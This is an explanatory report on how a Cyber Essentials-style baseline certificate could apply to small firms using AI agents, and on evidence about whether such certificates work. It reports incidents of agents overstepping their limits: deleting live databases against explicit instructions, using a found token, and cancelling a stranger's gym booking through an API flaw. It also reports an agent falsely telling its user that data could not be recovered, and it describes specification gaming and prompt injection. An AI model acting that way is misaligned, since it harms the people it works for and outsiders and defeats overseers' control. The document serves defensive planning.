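# Baseline certification for small organizations that use AI agents

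## What is a baseline certificate, and what would one for AI agents certify?

Baseline certification lets an organization show outsiders that it meets a short, fixed list of minimum controls, which are measures that prevent, limit, detect or repair failures. Britain and Singapore both run such schemes for cyber security, and researchers have studied the British one, Cyber Essentials, most closely. No such scheme for AI agents has a record of results yet, so the case for one has to rest on evidence from cyber security, evidence about agents, and a good deal of inference to connect the two.

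Suppose a twelve-person firm has connected an AI agent to its shared mailbox and accounting software. The agent opens incoming invoices, matches them to orders and pays them. A large customer, whose correspondence is in that mailbox, asks for proof that this is under control. The firm has no security staff. It can write a letter describing what it has done, but the customer can't easily check it, and every other supplier will write a different one. A baseline certificate would replace those letters with a standard document that means the same thing for every supplier.

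### Agents, deployers and suppliers

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans steps and acts through other systems, for instance by sending email, changing records or paying bills. A chatbot drafts an email, but a person sends it. Dynamic Business' *Letting AI act for you?*, an Australian news report of October 2026, uses this difference to distinguish agents from chatbots. The Australian Cyber Security Centre defines agents as systems that connect to other software and can reason, plan and act without a person approving each step. The same product can be a chatbot or an agent depending on its settings. An assistant that drafts replies becomes an agent once somebody allows it to send them.

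The firm of twelve is the deployer, the organization that puts the agent into use. A supplier is a company that provides the agent, the model it uses or the platform it runs on, and these may well be three different companies. Many small firms also pay a managed service provider, an outside business that runs their computers, and that provider may be the one that switches on the agent.

### How many small firms use them

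Small firms have taken up AI quickly. According to the ONS, Britain's statistics office, 28% of businesses with fewer than ten employees used at least one AI technology in June 2026. Among businesses with ten or more, the share was about 35%, up from 12% in late 2023. The *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026) reported a higher share, 51% of firms with 10 to 49 employees, but it covered only firms that handle digital data, and its questions about AI were broader.

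Agents are much rarer, as far as anyone has measured. Australia's National AI Centre surveys at least 400 small and medium-sized businesses a month. Leaver's *AI adoption insights* (2026) reported that 43% of them had adopted AI to some degree between December 2025 and February 2026 and that agents remained "largely untapped", but it gave no percentage for agents. *AI Adoption Research* (2026), from the British technology department, DSIT, found that 16% of 3,500 businesses used AI and 7% of those users had agents, or roughly one business in a hundred. But the interviews ended in May 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since. The OECD's *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (Bianchini, Lasheras Sancho and Larraín Aylwin, 2026) found some small firms experimenting with agents, but its sample does not represent small firms in general.

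In the *UK Business Data Survey 2026*, only 5% of businesses using AI had tools that make decisions with no human involved, which is the nearest recent proxy for agents. Among small firms using AI, 31% had tools built into their existing systems, such as an assistant inside Microsoft 365 or AI features in finance software. Those firms seem the most likely future applicants, because an assistant already built into email or accounting software needs only wider permissions to start acting there. Only 17% of small firms using AI had a formal written policy on it.

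### How Cyber Essentials works

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, owns the technical standard, and the company IASME runs the scheme. Everything in it follows from a threat model, a statement of which attacks the scheme is meant to stop. In this model, the attacker comes in over the internet and uses publicly known tools. NCSC's *Cyber Essentials* (2026), the current requirements document, explicitly excludes attacks that work only within range of a wireless signal, such as breaking into an office's Wi-Fi from the car park.

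Five controls answer that threat, and the web page NCSC's *Cyber Essentials* explains each in a line:

- Firewalls filter traffic between the internet and the firm's network.
- Secure configuration means setting up computers so as to leave few ways in.
- Security update management closes known holes in software before criminals use them.
- User access control settles who can reach data and services, and with what level of access.
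- Malware protection catches malicious software before it does harm.

The firm of twelve would first download the questions, which are free, and then pay a fee based on headcount. IASME's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists the fee as £320 plus VAT for up to nine employees, £440 for 10 to 49, £500 for 50 to 249 and £600 above that, so the firm owes £440 plus VAT. It has six months to answer. A firm that has prepared its answers may need only about an hour to fill in the form, although fixing any problems the questions reveal can take far longer. A board member signs a declaration that the answers are true. An outside assessor marks them, usually within three days, without scanning or testing anything. A firm that fails has two working days to correct simple problems and resubmit before it must pay again.

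A few faults mean automatic failure, including the use of unsupported software. Under IASME's *Important Update* (2026), from April 2026 a firm also fails automatically if it leaves multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) switched off on a cloud service that offers it, or takes more than 14 days to install critical security updates.

Cyber Essentials Plus covers the same five controls and adds a technical audit. The assessor scans the network from inside and outside, then tests a random sample of the systems in scope, typically about a tenth. There is no official fee because the price depends on the network's size and complexity. One certification body, Forensic Control (2026), charges firms of 10 to 49 users £1,600 plus VAT for Plus alone and £2,250 for both levels together.

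Both certificates expire after twelve months, and the firm has to answer the whole questionnaire again each year, including any questions that have changed.

### Why the list stopped at five

Chris Ensor, a deputy director of the NCSC, says in its brochure *Cyber Essentials* that industry had challenged GCHQ to name the controls that really mattered. GCHQ had been investigating break-ins at several large organizations and judged that a capable attacker was behind each of them. But the attackers had used ordinary techniques, and one or more of five controls would have stopped the attacks from progressing. Staff then checked those five controls against the narrower threat of an internet attack using public tools.

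Outside groups, including IASME, joined the discussion, which produced many more candidates. The agency asked whether each would make a tangible difference given the threat model, and judged that every addition would make the scheme harder and more expensive for applicants. It kept the original five. Concern about cost also decided how firms would prove compliance. Existing security assessments could be prohibitively expensive, whereas a self-assessment validated by an outsider could have a fixed price. Independent testing became the option for customers who needed more confidence.

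Some of the omissions are surprising. The NCSC "highly" recommends backups but does not require them. It calls asset management, which means keeping an accurate record of devices and software, a core security function, but does not make it one of the five controls. Ensor does not discuss each rejected candidate, but backups were probably left out because they help a firm recover from an attack and do not keep the attacker out.

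This account comes from an official whose agency owns the scheme, and it was written a decade afterwards. The original evidence also came from large organizations, not twelve-person firms. Still, the method looks worth copying. The agency started from incidents it had investigated, described one kind of attack in a sentence, and used that sentence to reject good ideas that fell outside it.

The list of controls would carry over less well. Cyber Essentials is about outsiders getting in, whereas the firm has given its agent a login. User access control comes closest to the problem, since it deals with how much access an account has. A provisional threat model for agents might be that an ordinary commercial agent, using access the firm gave it, does damage because it misjudges its task or because someone has planted instructions in an email, web page or file that it reads (prompt injection).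 This deliberately excludes staff who paste secrets into chatbots and thefts from the supplier. Backups, which Cyber Essentials leaves optional, have a much stronger claim to be required under this model. A firewall can't restore records that an agent has wrongly deleted, but a backup can.

### How much checking stands behind a claim

A list of controls can come with very different amounts of checking, and people often say "certified" without specifying which they mean.

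| Level | Who checks | What the check involves | Price for a firm of twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Nobody | The firm reads official advice and follows as much of it as it likes | Free |
| Self-declaration | Nobody outside the firm | The firm states that it meets a list | Staff time |
| Verified self-assessment | An outside assessor | The assessor reads and marks the firm's answers | £440 + VAT (Cyber Essentials) |
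| Technical audit | An outside assessor | The assessor marks the answers and tests a sample of systems | £2,250 + VAT for both levels (Forensic Control) |
| Management-system certification | An outside auditor | The auditor examines how the firm finds and handles its own risks | Upwards of about £6,000 (ISO/IEC 27001) |

The price in the last row comes from *How do you become cyber certified*, a guide from ICAEW, the English and Welsh accountants' institute, which gives a range from around £6,000 for the smallest businesses to £30,000 for large ones. Besides cost, ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, differs from Cyber Essentials in how controls are chosen. It is a management-system standard, so the firm works out its own risks and chooses controls to suit them, and the auditor judges that process, whereas Cyber Essentials gives every applicant the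 same list of controls. Pye Tait Consulting's *Process Evaluation of the Cyber Essentials Scheme* (2023), commissioned by the British government, calls the scheme prescriptive rather than risk-based and attributes some users' difficulties to that. On a scale of one to ten, users rated the appropriateness of the controls at 7.1 on average, and the smallest firms rated it at 6.6.

A prescriptive list still looks like the better starting point for a small firm that uses agents. A risk-based standard depends on someone in the firm who can say what an agent might do wrong, and a firm of twelve people rarely employs such a person. An assessor can also mark a fixed list quickly. When firms apply through IASME's website, IASME pays the assessor's company £195 for each small client, according to the schedule of charges by Philpott, Reeves and Cross (2020), last revised in May 2026. That fee covers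 little more than a careful reading of the answers.

Singapore's basic mark involves much the same level of checking. An independent assessor does a desk review of the firm's self-assessment, as BSI's *CSA SG Cyber Safe* explains, but the certificate lasts two years instead of one.

### Product, organization or deployment

Whoever designs a certificate for agents must also decide what it is a certificate *of*.

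A certificate could cover the agent as the supplier sells it. Small firms would like this, because the supplier would do the work. But the same agent may only sort mail in one office and pay invoices in another, and most of the difference in risk comes from permissions that the deployer sets. Cloud software raises the same problem, and the NCSC handles it by dividing up the work. For a service such as Microsoft 365, it typically expects the provider to handle firewalls, updates and malware protection, the provider and customer to share secure configuration, and the customer alone to handle user access control. The applicant remains responsible for all five controls. Where the provider implements one, the applicant must make sure that the provider has committed to it in the contract or in a document the contract refers to. The work for agents would probably be divided similarly, since only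 the supplier can make the model harder to fool, while decisions such as whether it can open the payroll folder belong to the deployer alone.

A certificate could instead cover a single deployment, such as one agent with access to a particular mailbox and bank account and a fixed set of permissions. The customer would learn the most from this kind of certificate, but it would go out of date as soon as someone connected the agent to a second mailbox. A twelve-person firm cannot bring in an assessor every time it changes a setting.

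Cyber Essentials certifies the organization within a stated scope. The scope normally covers everything the firm uses to do business, and the firm has to justify anything it leaves out. It may not leave out cloud services. Accounts the firm owns are in scope even when a managed service provider uses them. Since April 2026 the firm can attach a full description of the scope, which customers can look up online.

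An agent scheme could adopt nearly all of this arrangement. It would certify the organization, and the certificate would list the organization's agents and the systems each can change. A counterpart to the rule on cloud services could require the scope to include every agent that can spend money or write to customers.

### What the certificate could and could not promise

At the questionnaire level, an honest certificate for the twelve-person firm would say roughly that, on the date of issue, a director declared that a fixed list of controls was in place for every agent in scope, and that an outside assessor read the answers and found that they met the standard. After a technical audit, the assessor could add that the controls had worked on a sample.

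A baseline certificate should cover settings that an assessor can check, not the quality of the agent's judgement. For example, it could state that the bank refuses any payment above £500 from the agent's account, because an assessor can ask for a screenshot or watch someone attempt a payment of £501. No assessor could establish for a few hundred pounds that the agent pays only genuine invoices, because that is a prediction about how a model will handle mail that has not arrived yet. Cyber Essentials assessments are limited in much the same way. They cover whether the firm installs critical updates within 14 days, not whether anyone will ever break in.

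A certificate also shows only that controls were in place at a particular time. IASME describes Cyber Essentials as a "point in time" assessment, and its 2026 changes define that point as the day of issue. In the declaration, the director now also acknowledges a duty to keep the controls in place for the rest of the year. More can change in a year with agents, because a supplier can replace the underlying model without the firm changing anything. The bank's £500 limit would still apply after the replacement, but test results showing that the old model ignored planted instructions might not hold for the new one.

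It would also be wrong to claim that a new certificate reduces incidents without comparing certified and uncertified firms over several years. Even for Cyber Essentials, that comparison is harder to interpret than the headline figures suggest.

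## What goes wrong when small organizations use AI agents?

A threat model is too narrow if it covers only agents that misjudge their tasks and outsiders who plant instructions in what agents read. In a widely reported Australian case, a customer's agent harmed a business. In several other cases there was no attack, and the trouble began with a login token left in an unrelated file or a prepaid balance that kept refilling automatically.

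### Five kinds of failure

Failures are easiest to sort by their trigger, because the trigger largely determines who can act on them. Six cyber security agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States published joint guidance in May 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, as the guidance is titled, gives examples of several types of failure.

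The simplest kind of failure is an error by the agent. The twelve-person firm's agent reads an invoice for £1,840 as £18,400, or mistakes the live customer list for a test copy and deletes it.

Specification gaming means meeting the literal goal in a way the user did not intend. If the firm tells its agent to clear all overdue invoices by Friday, the agent might mark the disputed ones as settled. In the agencies' example, an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible disables security updates to avoid reboots. Better models will probably make fewer mistakes, but they may also be better at finding loopholes, so a firm can't rely on upgrades to prevent specification gaming.

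An invoice could contain a prompt injection, such as a line telling the firm's agent to send this month's payment to a new account. The agencies describe phishing emails with hidden instructions that make an agent download malware when it reads them, and they expect input filters to help only partially.

An outsider may also take over an agent's login or supply it with a harmful tool. Agents identify themselves to other services with secret keys or tokens, which work like passwords, and thieves can steal these when a firm stores them carelessly or shares one among several agents. An attacker can also publish a harmful tool under a name close to that of a legitimate one, so that an agent or its owner picks it by mistake. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, so a misleading description can make a harmful tool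 more likely to be picked.

Finally, runaway costs can occur because many agents run on services that charge by use. When an agent keeps retrying a step that can't succeed, the organization pays for every attempt.

### How the agencies divide up the risks

The joint guidance has five types of its own:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent holds more access than its task requires. In the agencies' scenario, a procurement agent has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in its workflow inherits all of that access, alters contracts and approves payments, and the records look legitimate because a trusted agent did everything.
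- Design and configuration risks come from an insecure setup, such as an outside component that nobody vetted, or a permission that the system checks once at startup and never again.
- Behavior risks cover agents acting in ways nobody foresaw. Specification gaming is here, and so are misread instructions, deception and manipulation by attackers.
- Structural risks come from the connections among agents, tools and outside data. A small fault can set several agents handing a task back and forth until they exhaust the system's resources.
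- Accountability risks appear afterwards, when several agents have each taken part of a decision and scattered logs make it hard to establish which one went wrong.

These types describe where a weakness is, whereas an owner first notices missing money or records. One incident therefore tends to fall under several types. Mistakes, gaming and prompt injection are all behavior problems, but how much damage they do depends on privilege. A stolen login is mainly a privilege problem, a malicious add-on is a design and structure problem, and a runaway bill is usually a structure problem. Accountability differs from the other types because poor records make a wrong payment slower to find and harder to correct but don't cause it.

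The agencies wrote their guidance for governments, critical infrastructure and industry, and some of their concerns hardly apply to a firm with one agent in its accounting software. For example, small offices rarely use elaborate chains of cooperating agents. A small firm has the most to gain from limiting an agent's privileges, because it can remove access without understanding the model. According to the guidance, those privileges directly determine how much risk the agent can introduce.

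### A customer's agent at a Melbourne gym

Andrew, who works for an Australian company that sells AI products, was trying out OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, when he asked it to get him into a popular class at his gym. TechSpot's *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026) reports that the agent worked through the online booking system and soon said it had found a way to reserve places weeks before booking normally opened. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), it used the flaw to book him into classes months beyond the usual limit.

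Andrew was also fourth on the waiting list for a class that week, and he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent discovered that the booking system's API, the interface other software uses to communicate with it, never checked whose reservation a user was cancelling. It tested this by cancelling the place of the person at the top of the list, which moved Andrew up to third. He asked the agent to put the person back, and it replied that it couldn't.

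The loss was one place on a waiting list. The published details come largely from Andrew and from the agent's messages to him, and the member who lost the place has not spoken publicly. Still, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) issued a note the day after ABC News broke the story, linking the episode to its earlier warning about specification gaming.

An authorization check in the gym's booking software would have stopped the incident by letting customers cancel only their own reservations. A gym doesn't usually write its booking software, and Gupta (2026), in *Melbourne gym hack shows what happens when AI agents meet weak security*, suggests that businesses ask their suppliers what checks separate one customer's account from another's. A rule that the agent needs Andrew's approval before it cancels anything would also have been enough, provided some system outside the agent enforced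 it.

A certificate covering the gym's own agents would have been irrelevant. Defending a website against other people's agents is ordinary web security, and a short list of controls for deployers can't also cover it. But the twelve-person firm's agent uses suppliers' ordering sites and customers' portals, and it could do to one of them what Andrew's agent did to the gym. Gupta reports that nobody involved in the gym case is clearly liable under current Australian law. A large customer asking for a certificate would presumably want to know about this kind of harm too, so the threat model has to include damage to outsiders.

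### The live database at SaaStr

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an app for SaaStr, the community he founded for people in the subscription software business. He was using Replit, a platform whose agent writes and runs software from requests in plain English. Nine days in, the agent deleted the live database, which by SaaStr's account held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

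Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing may change, and had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. After the deletion, the agent told him that recovery was impossible, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data by hand. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

The agent could do this because it had direct access to the live data while it was still developing the app. Lemkin's team had assumed that the working and live versions used separate databases, but they shared one. Masad soon announced that Replit would automatically separate the development and live databases, and according to Replit's documentation, agent sessions now connect to the development database. If the databases had been separated this way in July, the agent's commands would have affected test data instead.

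Only Replit could make that change to its product, and SaaStr maintains that users had no way to enforce a real freeze there either. A careful customer could still have limited the harm by keeping real records out of an unfinished app or by keeping a copy elsewhere. The eleven warnings only gave the model more text to read, whereas a system outside the agent enforces a hard limit whatever the agent does.

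The agent's statement that it had "panicked", which press coverage emphasized, is weak evidence about the cause. An agent asked to explain itself produces a plausible explanation, and this one had also confidently made a false statement about whether the data could be restored.

### The token at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and customer records for car-rental businesses. On April 24, 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a practice copy of the system. The company's founder, Jer Crane, describes what happened next in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

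The agent hit a login that didn't match and tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data. It needed a token to do so and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions. The volume turned out to hold the live database. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's system didn't ask for confirmation. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so those disappeared too. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old.

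On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Crane published this account while the data still seemed to be lost, but Railway recovered it by the Monday. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab reports that the customer has all its data back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) also describes the restoration as apparently complete. The damage was therefore limited to a weekend of disruption for PocketOS and its customers, and the cleanup afterwards. It could easily have been worse, since more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible.

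Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have prevented it. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to restrict a token, so every token could do everything. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including ones limited to a single project, but concedes that the process for creating them "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". If so, PocketOS could have applied least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires, but the option was hard to find. The question "what can each of your agents' tokens delete?" on a questionnaire might have prompted someone to look for it. The question would have had to cover tokens the firm never meant the agent to use, since the agent found this one on its own.

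Two other controls would have helped. The first is a delay on deletions. Railway's website already held them for 48 hours so that users could undo them, but the agent used Railway's API, which deleted immediately. Railway has since added the delay to the API. The second is a backup with a different company, which would have survived. A firm of any size can arrange one.

Here too, the agent had been given written instructions not to run destructive commands. Crane concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing", and SaaStr's eleven warnings support that conclusion. The two cases show that written rules can fail, but not that they usually do, because people rarely write posts about agents that obeyed their instructions. The possibility of failure is probably reason enough to base a certificate on what a token can delete rather than on what the instructions say.

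### Bills that nobody was watching

Runaway costs have caused smaller incidents. For the best-sourced one, *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Branden Jenkins, who runs the billing-software company Maxio, found that an agent had wasted $1,000 on tokens over a weekend. Tokens here are the units AI suppliers use to meter usage, not login tokens. *The token wallet that refilled itself* (Churchill, 2026) adds that Jenkins had set the agent's prepaid balance to charge his card another $1,000 whenever it ran out. This matters for a baseline because a prepaid balance would normally act as a hard limit, and the refill setting removed it.

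Jenkins found the sum annoying rather than serious, but the person described in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) was billed enough to ask for donations. In May 2026 this person had an agent scan a hobbyists' computer network. The agent rented five large servers from Amazon's cloud service, AWS, for a job that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done. The bill reached $6,531 in 24 hours, and AWS later reduced it to $1,894. The agent had direct access to the cloud account, with no spending limit, and nobody had to approve the servers. This is a second-hand report of a single case, so the exact figures are less reliable than the account of how the bill came about.

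The largest bill comes from a global financial firm that had an agent reconciling its ledger. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, retells the case from a report by Google Cloud and its security arm Mandiant. The agent encountered a corrupted entry, the tool for formatting it failed, and the agent retried more than 15,000 times in under an hour, which cost about $50,000 and disrupted live transactions. A twelve-person firm's account is unlikely to allow so much spending so quickly, but its agent may well encounter a corrupted invoice.

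Charges can build up before anyone responds to a billing alert, the email most businesses rely on to tell them that spending has passed a threshold. Heaton (2026) points out in *A billing alert is not a spending limit* that if the alert arrives at midnight on Saturday, charges continue until somebody reads it on Monday. In the ledger case, somebody would have had to read the alert and act within the hour. A cap that halts the service would have limited all three bills. AWS announced one in September 2026, though only some customers have it so far, and Google Cloud now offers one too. Until recently, a small firm that wanted a hard limit on its cloud bill might have had no simple way to set one.

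### Does the choice of model matter?

Willison (2026) notes that the gym agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and so did the agent at PocketOS. Two incidents, with no count of the jobs that went well, are too little evidence to tell whether the model causes more accidents than its rivals. The settings also differed, as one agent had browser-like access to a stranger's booking system and the other had access to a developer's files.

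Crane stresses that PocketOS had paid for Anthropic's flagship model, to answer in advance the objection that it should have bought a better one. Models surely differ in how often they take shortcuts or overstep, and a firm that can choose a more careful one should. But a test score is an average over somebody else's tasks. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance warns that an agent may act differently on identical prompts, and that agents may change their behavior while under evaluation. A score also stops applying once the supplier replaces the model. A baseline could require the firm to record which model each agent uses, but requiring a particular score would tie the certificate to something the firm can neither control nor check.

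### Nobody knows how often this happens

No reliable incident rate exists for small firms that use agents. Calculating one requires a count of incidents over some period, a count of the firms or agents exposed, and an agreed definition of "incident". All three are missing, and even the number of small firms with agents is a rough guess.

Public case lists can't fill the gap, because they miss incidents that nobody makes public. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI, has entries for both deletions (*SaaStr* and *Railway API*) because Lemkin documented the experiment on social media as it happened and Crane wrote a long post for founders and reporters. An accountant whose agent emailed one client's figures to another would have good reason to keep quiet, and might not even have noticed.

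The lists can also preserve an early version of events. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), which has an AI-generated summary, records "significant data loss", although Railway recovered the data. The SaaStr entry is also filed under loss of production data, but Lemkin got the data back. Anyone adding up such entries to estimate losses would overstate these two and miss unreported incidents.

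Surveys by security vendors produce percentages, but the vendors sell a remedy for the problem they are measuring. They also tend to question the people they sell to, typically security managers in larger companies, and a firm of twelve has no such manager. The surveys usually give the share of respondents who have "experienced an agent incident", which may combine blocked attempts, wrong answers and emptied accounts. That figure doesn't show how many agents the respondents ran or for how long, so a small firm couldn't work out its own odds from even an honest survey of this kind.

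Most of the documented cases involve coding agents and cloud accounts, because software people use agents heavily and talk about them online. The most likely applicants for a certificate, however, have an assistant inside their email or accounting software. None of the cases involves an agent paying a false invoice or writing to the wrong customer, and the joint guidance uses invented scenarios to illustrate prompt injection, stolen logins and malicious add-ons. This does not show that such incidents are rare, but the case for controls against them rests on how agents work rather than on documented incidents like those that support backups and narrow access.

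### What the deployer can do about each failure

Given these cases, the threat model might be that an ordinary commercial agent harms the firm or an outsider, using access that the firm gave it or left within its reach. It does so because it misjudges or games its task, follows planted instructions, comes under the control of someone with a stolen login or a malicious add-on, or keeps spending when it should stop. This threat model still does not cover secrets that staff paste into chatbots, break-ins at the supplier, or attacks on the firm's website by other people's agents.

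The markings in the table are judgements based on a few cases and the agencies' scenarios. "Preventable" means preventable if the product offers the relevant setting, which the product SaaStr used did not.

| Failure | Agencies' main risk types | Who can act | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake in a system the agent needs for its task | Behavior | Limitable by the deployer | A separate backup; approval for large or irreversible actions |
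| Mistake in a system the agent had no need to reach | Privilege; design and configuration | Preventable by the deployer | Narrow access; no spare tokens within reach |
| Specification gaming | Behavior | Limitable by the deployer | Approval before actions that affect other people |
| Prompt injection | Behavior; privilege | Limitable by the deployer | Little access to money or secrets; the supplier can make the model harder to fool |
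| Stolen login | Privilege | Limitable by the deployer | A separate, narrow login for each agent |
| Malicious add-on chosen by the firm or its agent | Design and configuration; structure | Preventable by the deployer | A short list of approved add-ons |
| Approved add-on that an attacker later compromises | Structure | In the supplier's hands | Security at the add-on's maker; narrow access limits the harm |
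| Runaway cost | Structure | Preventable by the deployer | A cap that halts the service; no automatic refill |
| Instant deletion with no way to undo it | Design and configuration | In the supplier's hands | Delayed deletion; the deployer's own backup limits the harm |

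## Do basic cyber security certificates reduce incidents?

No certification scheme for AI agents has produced results yet, so the closest evidence comes from Cyber Essentials. British officials usually defend that scheme by citing a single figure, that certified organizations make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims. The Record reported that the cybersecurity minister, Feryal Clark, quoted the figure in an October 2024 speech marking the scheme's tenth anniversary and concluded that "Cyber Essentials is working".

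Clark is probably right that the scheme helps. There are good reasons to think the five controls block many of the attacks they were chosen for. But a firm can have the controls without the certificate, and the evidence on how much difference the certificate makes is much weaker than a reader might assume from the 92% figure.

### Where the 99% comes from

The oldest evidence is a study that the British government funded soon after the scheme began. *Cyber Security Controls Effectiveness* (Such, Vidler and colleagues, 2015) reported that the five controls mitigated more than 99% of the vulnerabilities it assessed in small firms. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can exploit.

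The researchers interviewed four firms, drew paper models of their networks and worked out what each flaw would let an attacker do, with and without the controls. They didn't carry out any attacks. The firms were a finance company of about 20 people, a scientific group of 20 to 25, a web developer with ten staff, and a hotel business whose office had one desktop computer and two laptops. They are reasonably close in size to the twelve-person firm with the invoice agent.

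The researchers picked 200 flaws at random from the public lists for 2013 and 2014, replacing any that didn't suit the study. They considered only "commodity-level" attacks, in which someone without a login remotely exploits a known flaw using tools that anyone can download or buy. They excluded abuse by insiders and attacks that involve tricking staff.

With the controls in place, 131 of the 200 flaws (about 66%) counted as mitigated, 61 as partially mitigated and eight as not mitigated. That means 96% were at least partially mitigated. Nearly all the partial cases were flaws that the software's maker had yet to fix. Even a firm that installs updates promptly is exposed to such flaws until a fix is available.

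The 99% figure includes partial mitigation and leaves out flaws in products that none of the four firms used. In the later journal version, *Basic Cyber Hygiene* by Such, Ciholas and colleagues, 137 of the flaws applied to at least one firm. The controls fully mitigated 95 of them (69%), partially mitigated 40 (29%) and did not mitigate the other two. Full and partial mitigation together come to 98.5%. The original report probably got above 99% by counting each flaw once for every network it appeared in.

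DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) nevertheless applies the 99% to all 200 flaws and describes them simply as mitigated. It also repeats the finding that none were mitigated without the controls, which is true of a firm with no protection at all. The firms in the study already had some protection. The hotel business had automatic updates and antivirus software, and of the 17 firms that answered an accompanying survey, most had a firewall and just over half managed their updates. Certification would have improved the partial protection of firms like these, a much smaller gain than going from nothing to 99%.

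The result also assumes almost perfect implementation, as Such and colleagues acknowledge, and they leave open how closely certified firms follow the rules. And it counts all flaws equally, although criminals exploit some constantly and others hardly ever, so stopping 99% of flaws could stop a higher or lower percentage of attacks.

### Working backwards from real breaches

*Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) analyzed breaches instead of flaws. A company that runs security for other organizations gave the researchers 50 incident reports, 45 of which had enough detail to use. For each of these, they drew a fault tree, a diagram of how smaller events combined to produce the breach, and marked where a control would have blocked the attacker. A second researcher checked every tree.

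The five Cyber Essentials controls alone would have stopped 17 of the 45 attacks (38%) in their opening phase. The other 28 also required measures from outside the scheme. When the researchers looked only at the earliest steps within that phase, the number that the controls alone would have stopped rose to 25 (56%). Among the extra measures, logging and monitoring would have helped in 26 cases and staff education in 23. Backups mattered in the nine ransomware cases, where criminals encrypt a victim's data and demand payment.

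The two studies disagree about how much individual controls help. Such and colleagues found that installing updates helped against 87.5% of the software flaws they studied, whereas Badva and colleagues found updates relevant in only 19 of 45 breaches. Firewalls and secure configuration were relevant in 39. Most of this difference probably comes from what each study examined. Such and colleagues started from a list of software flaws, which makes updates look important, and they excluded phishing emails, which began many of the real breaches that Badva and colleagues examined.

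The sample contains only attacks that succeeded, so 17 out of 45 is not the scheme's success rate. Attacks that a firewall blocked produced no incident reports. The researchers also knew each attacker's route when they decided which control would have blocked it, and they did not compare certified victims with uncertified ones.

Some certified organizations have been breached. *Mind the security gap*, a 2023 University of Strathclyde thesis, started from several prominent cases and concluded that customers could not rely on either level of the certificate as independent assurance. But the thesis concentrates on large organizations, and a few well-known breaches don't establish a breach rate, just as a few well-known accidents involving AI agents don't establish an accident rate.

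### Sixty, eighty, ninety-two

Insurance claims look like better evidence, because a firm normally claims after a real loss. NCSC's *Annual Review 2022* (2022) reported that certified small and medium-sized firms were 60% less likely to need to claim. The next year's review put the reduction at 80%, and NCSC's *Annual Review 2024* (2024) put it at 92%.

According to DSIT, the 80% figure comes from comparing 2022 claims by certified organizations with claims by others that had the same insurance policy but no certificate. This is a sensible comparison because both groups have the same cover and exclusions. Clark gave less detail about the 92% figure, describing the data only as "recent".

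The data behind these percentages do not appear to be public. A DSIT evaluation has a section on insurance, but it doesn't give the number of policies or claims, or break them down by firm size or trade. If the three figures are comparable, certified firms went from claiming at 40% of the uncertified rate to 8% of it within about two years. That is a surprisingly large drop, and without the underlying data, outsiders can't tell whether the scheme improved, the mix of firms changed, or there are so few claims that the percentage varies widely by chance.

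Officials have also become less precise about what the 92% figure describes. The government's overview page, *Cyber Essentials scheme*, attributes it to organizations "with the Cyber Essentials controls in place" and adds that the scheme helps protect against "almost all cyber threats". But the insurance comparison, at least as DSIT describes it, sorts firms by whether they have a certificate, and many uncertified firms have the controls. In a 2023 government survey that DSIT cites, a fifth of all businesses reported having all five controls. *Insuring Resilience*, a government publication on small firms' cyber insurance, also found that 65% had to meet specific security requirements set by insurers. If the uncertified policyholders are better protected than uncertified firms in general, the comparison understates the controls' effect.

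### Do the holders know they are insured?

The free insurance that comes with the certificate may push the figure the other way if the certified firms in the comparison held that policy, as seems likely. Certified organizations qualify if they are based in the UK, have certified their whole operation and have a turnover below £20 million. The policy covers up to £25,000 and includes a 24-hour legal and technical helpline. In the DSIT evaluation, 55% of users said they had qualified and opted in.

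Certified firms get their insurance policy free with the certificate. An uncertified firm with the same policy presumably sought it out and paid for it, so it is more likely to remember the policy when something goes wrong. If a certified firm forgets its free cover, it will pay for its own cleanup, and the insurer will record it as a certified firm without a claim.

Some certified firms also have other insurance. IASME's *Cyber Liability Insurance* says that they can't claim on two policies and can opt out of the free one. A firm that keeps both may well claim on the larger policy, and the free one would again show no claim.

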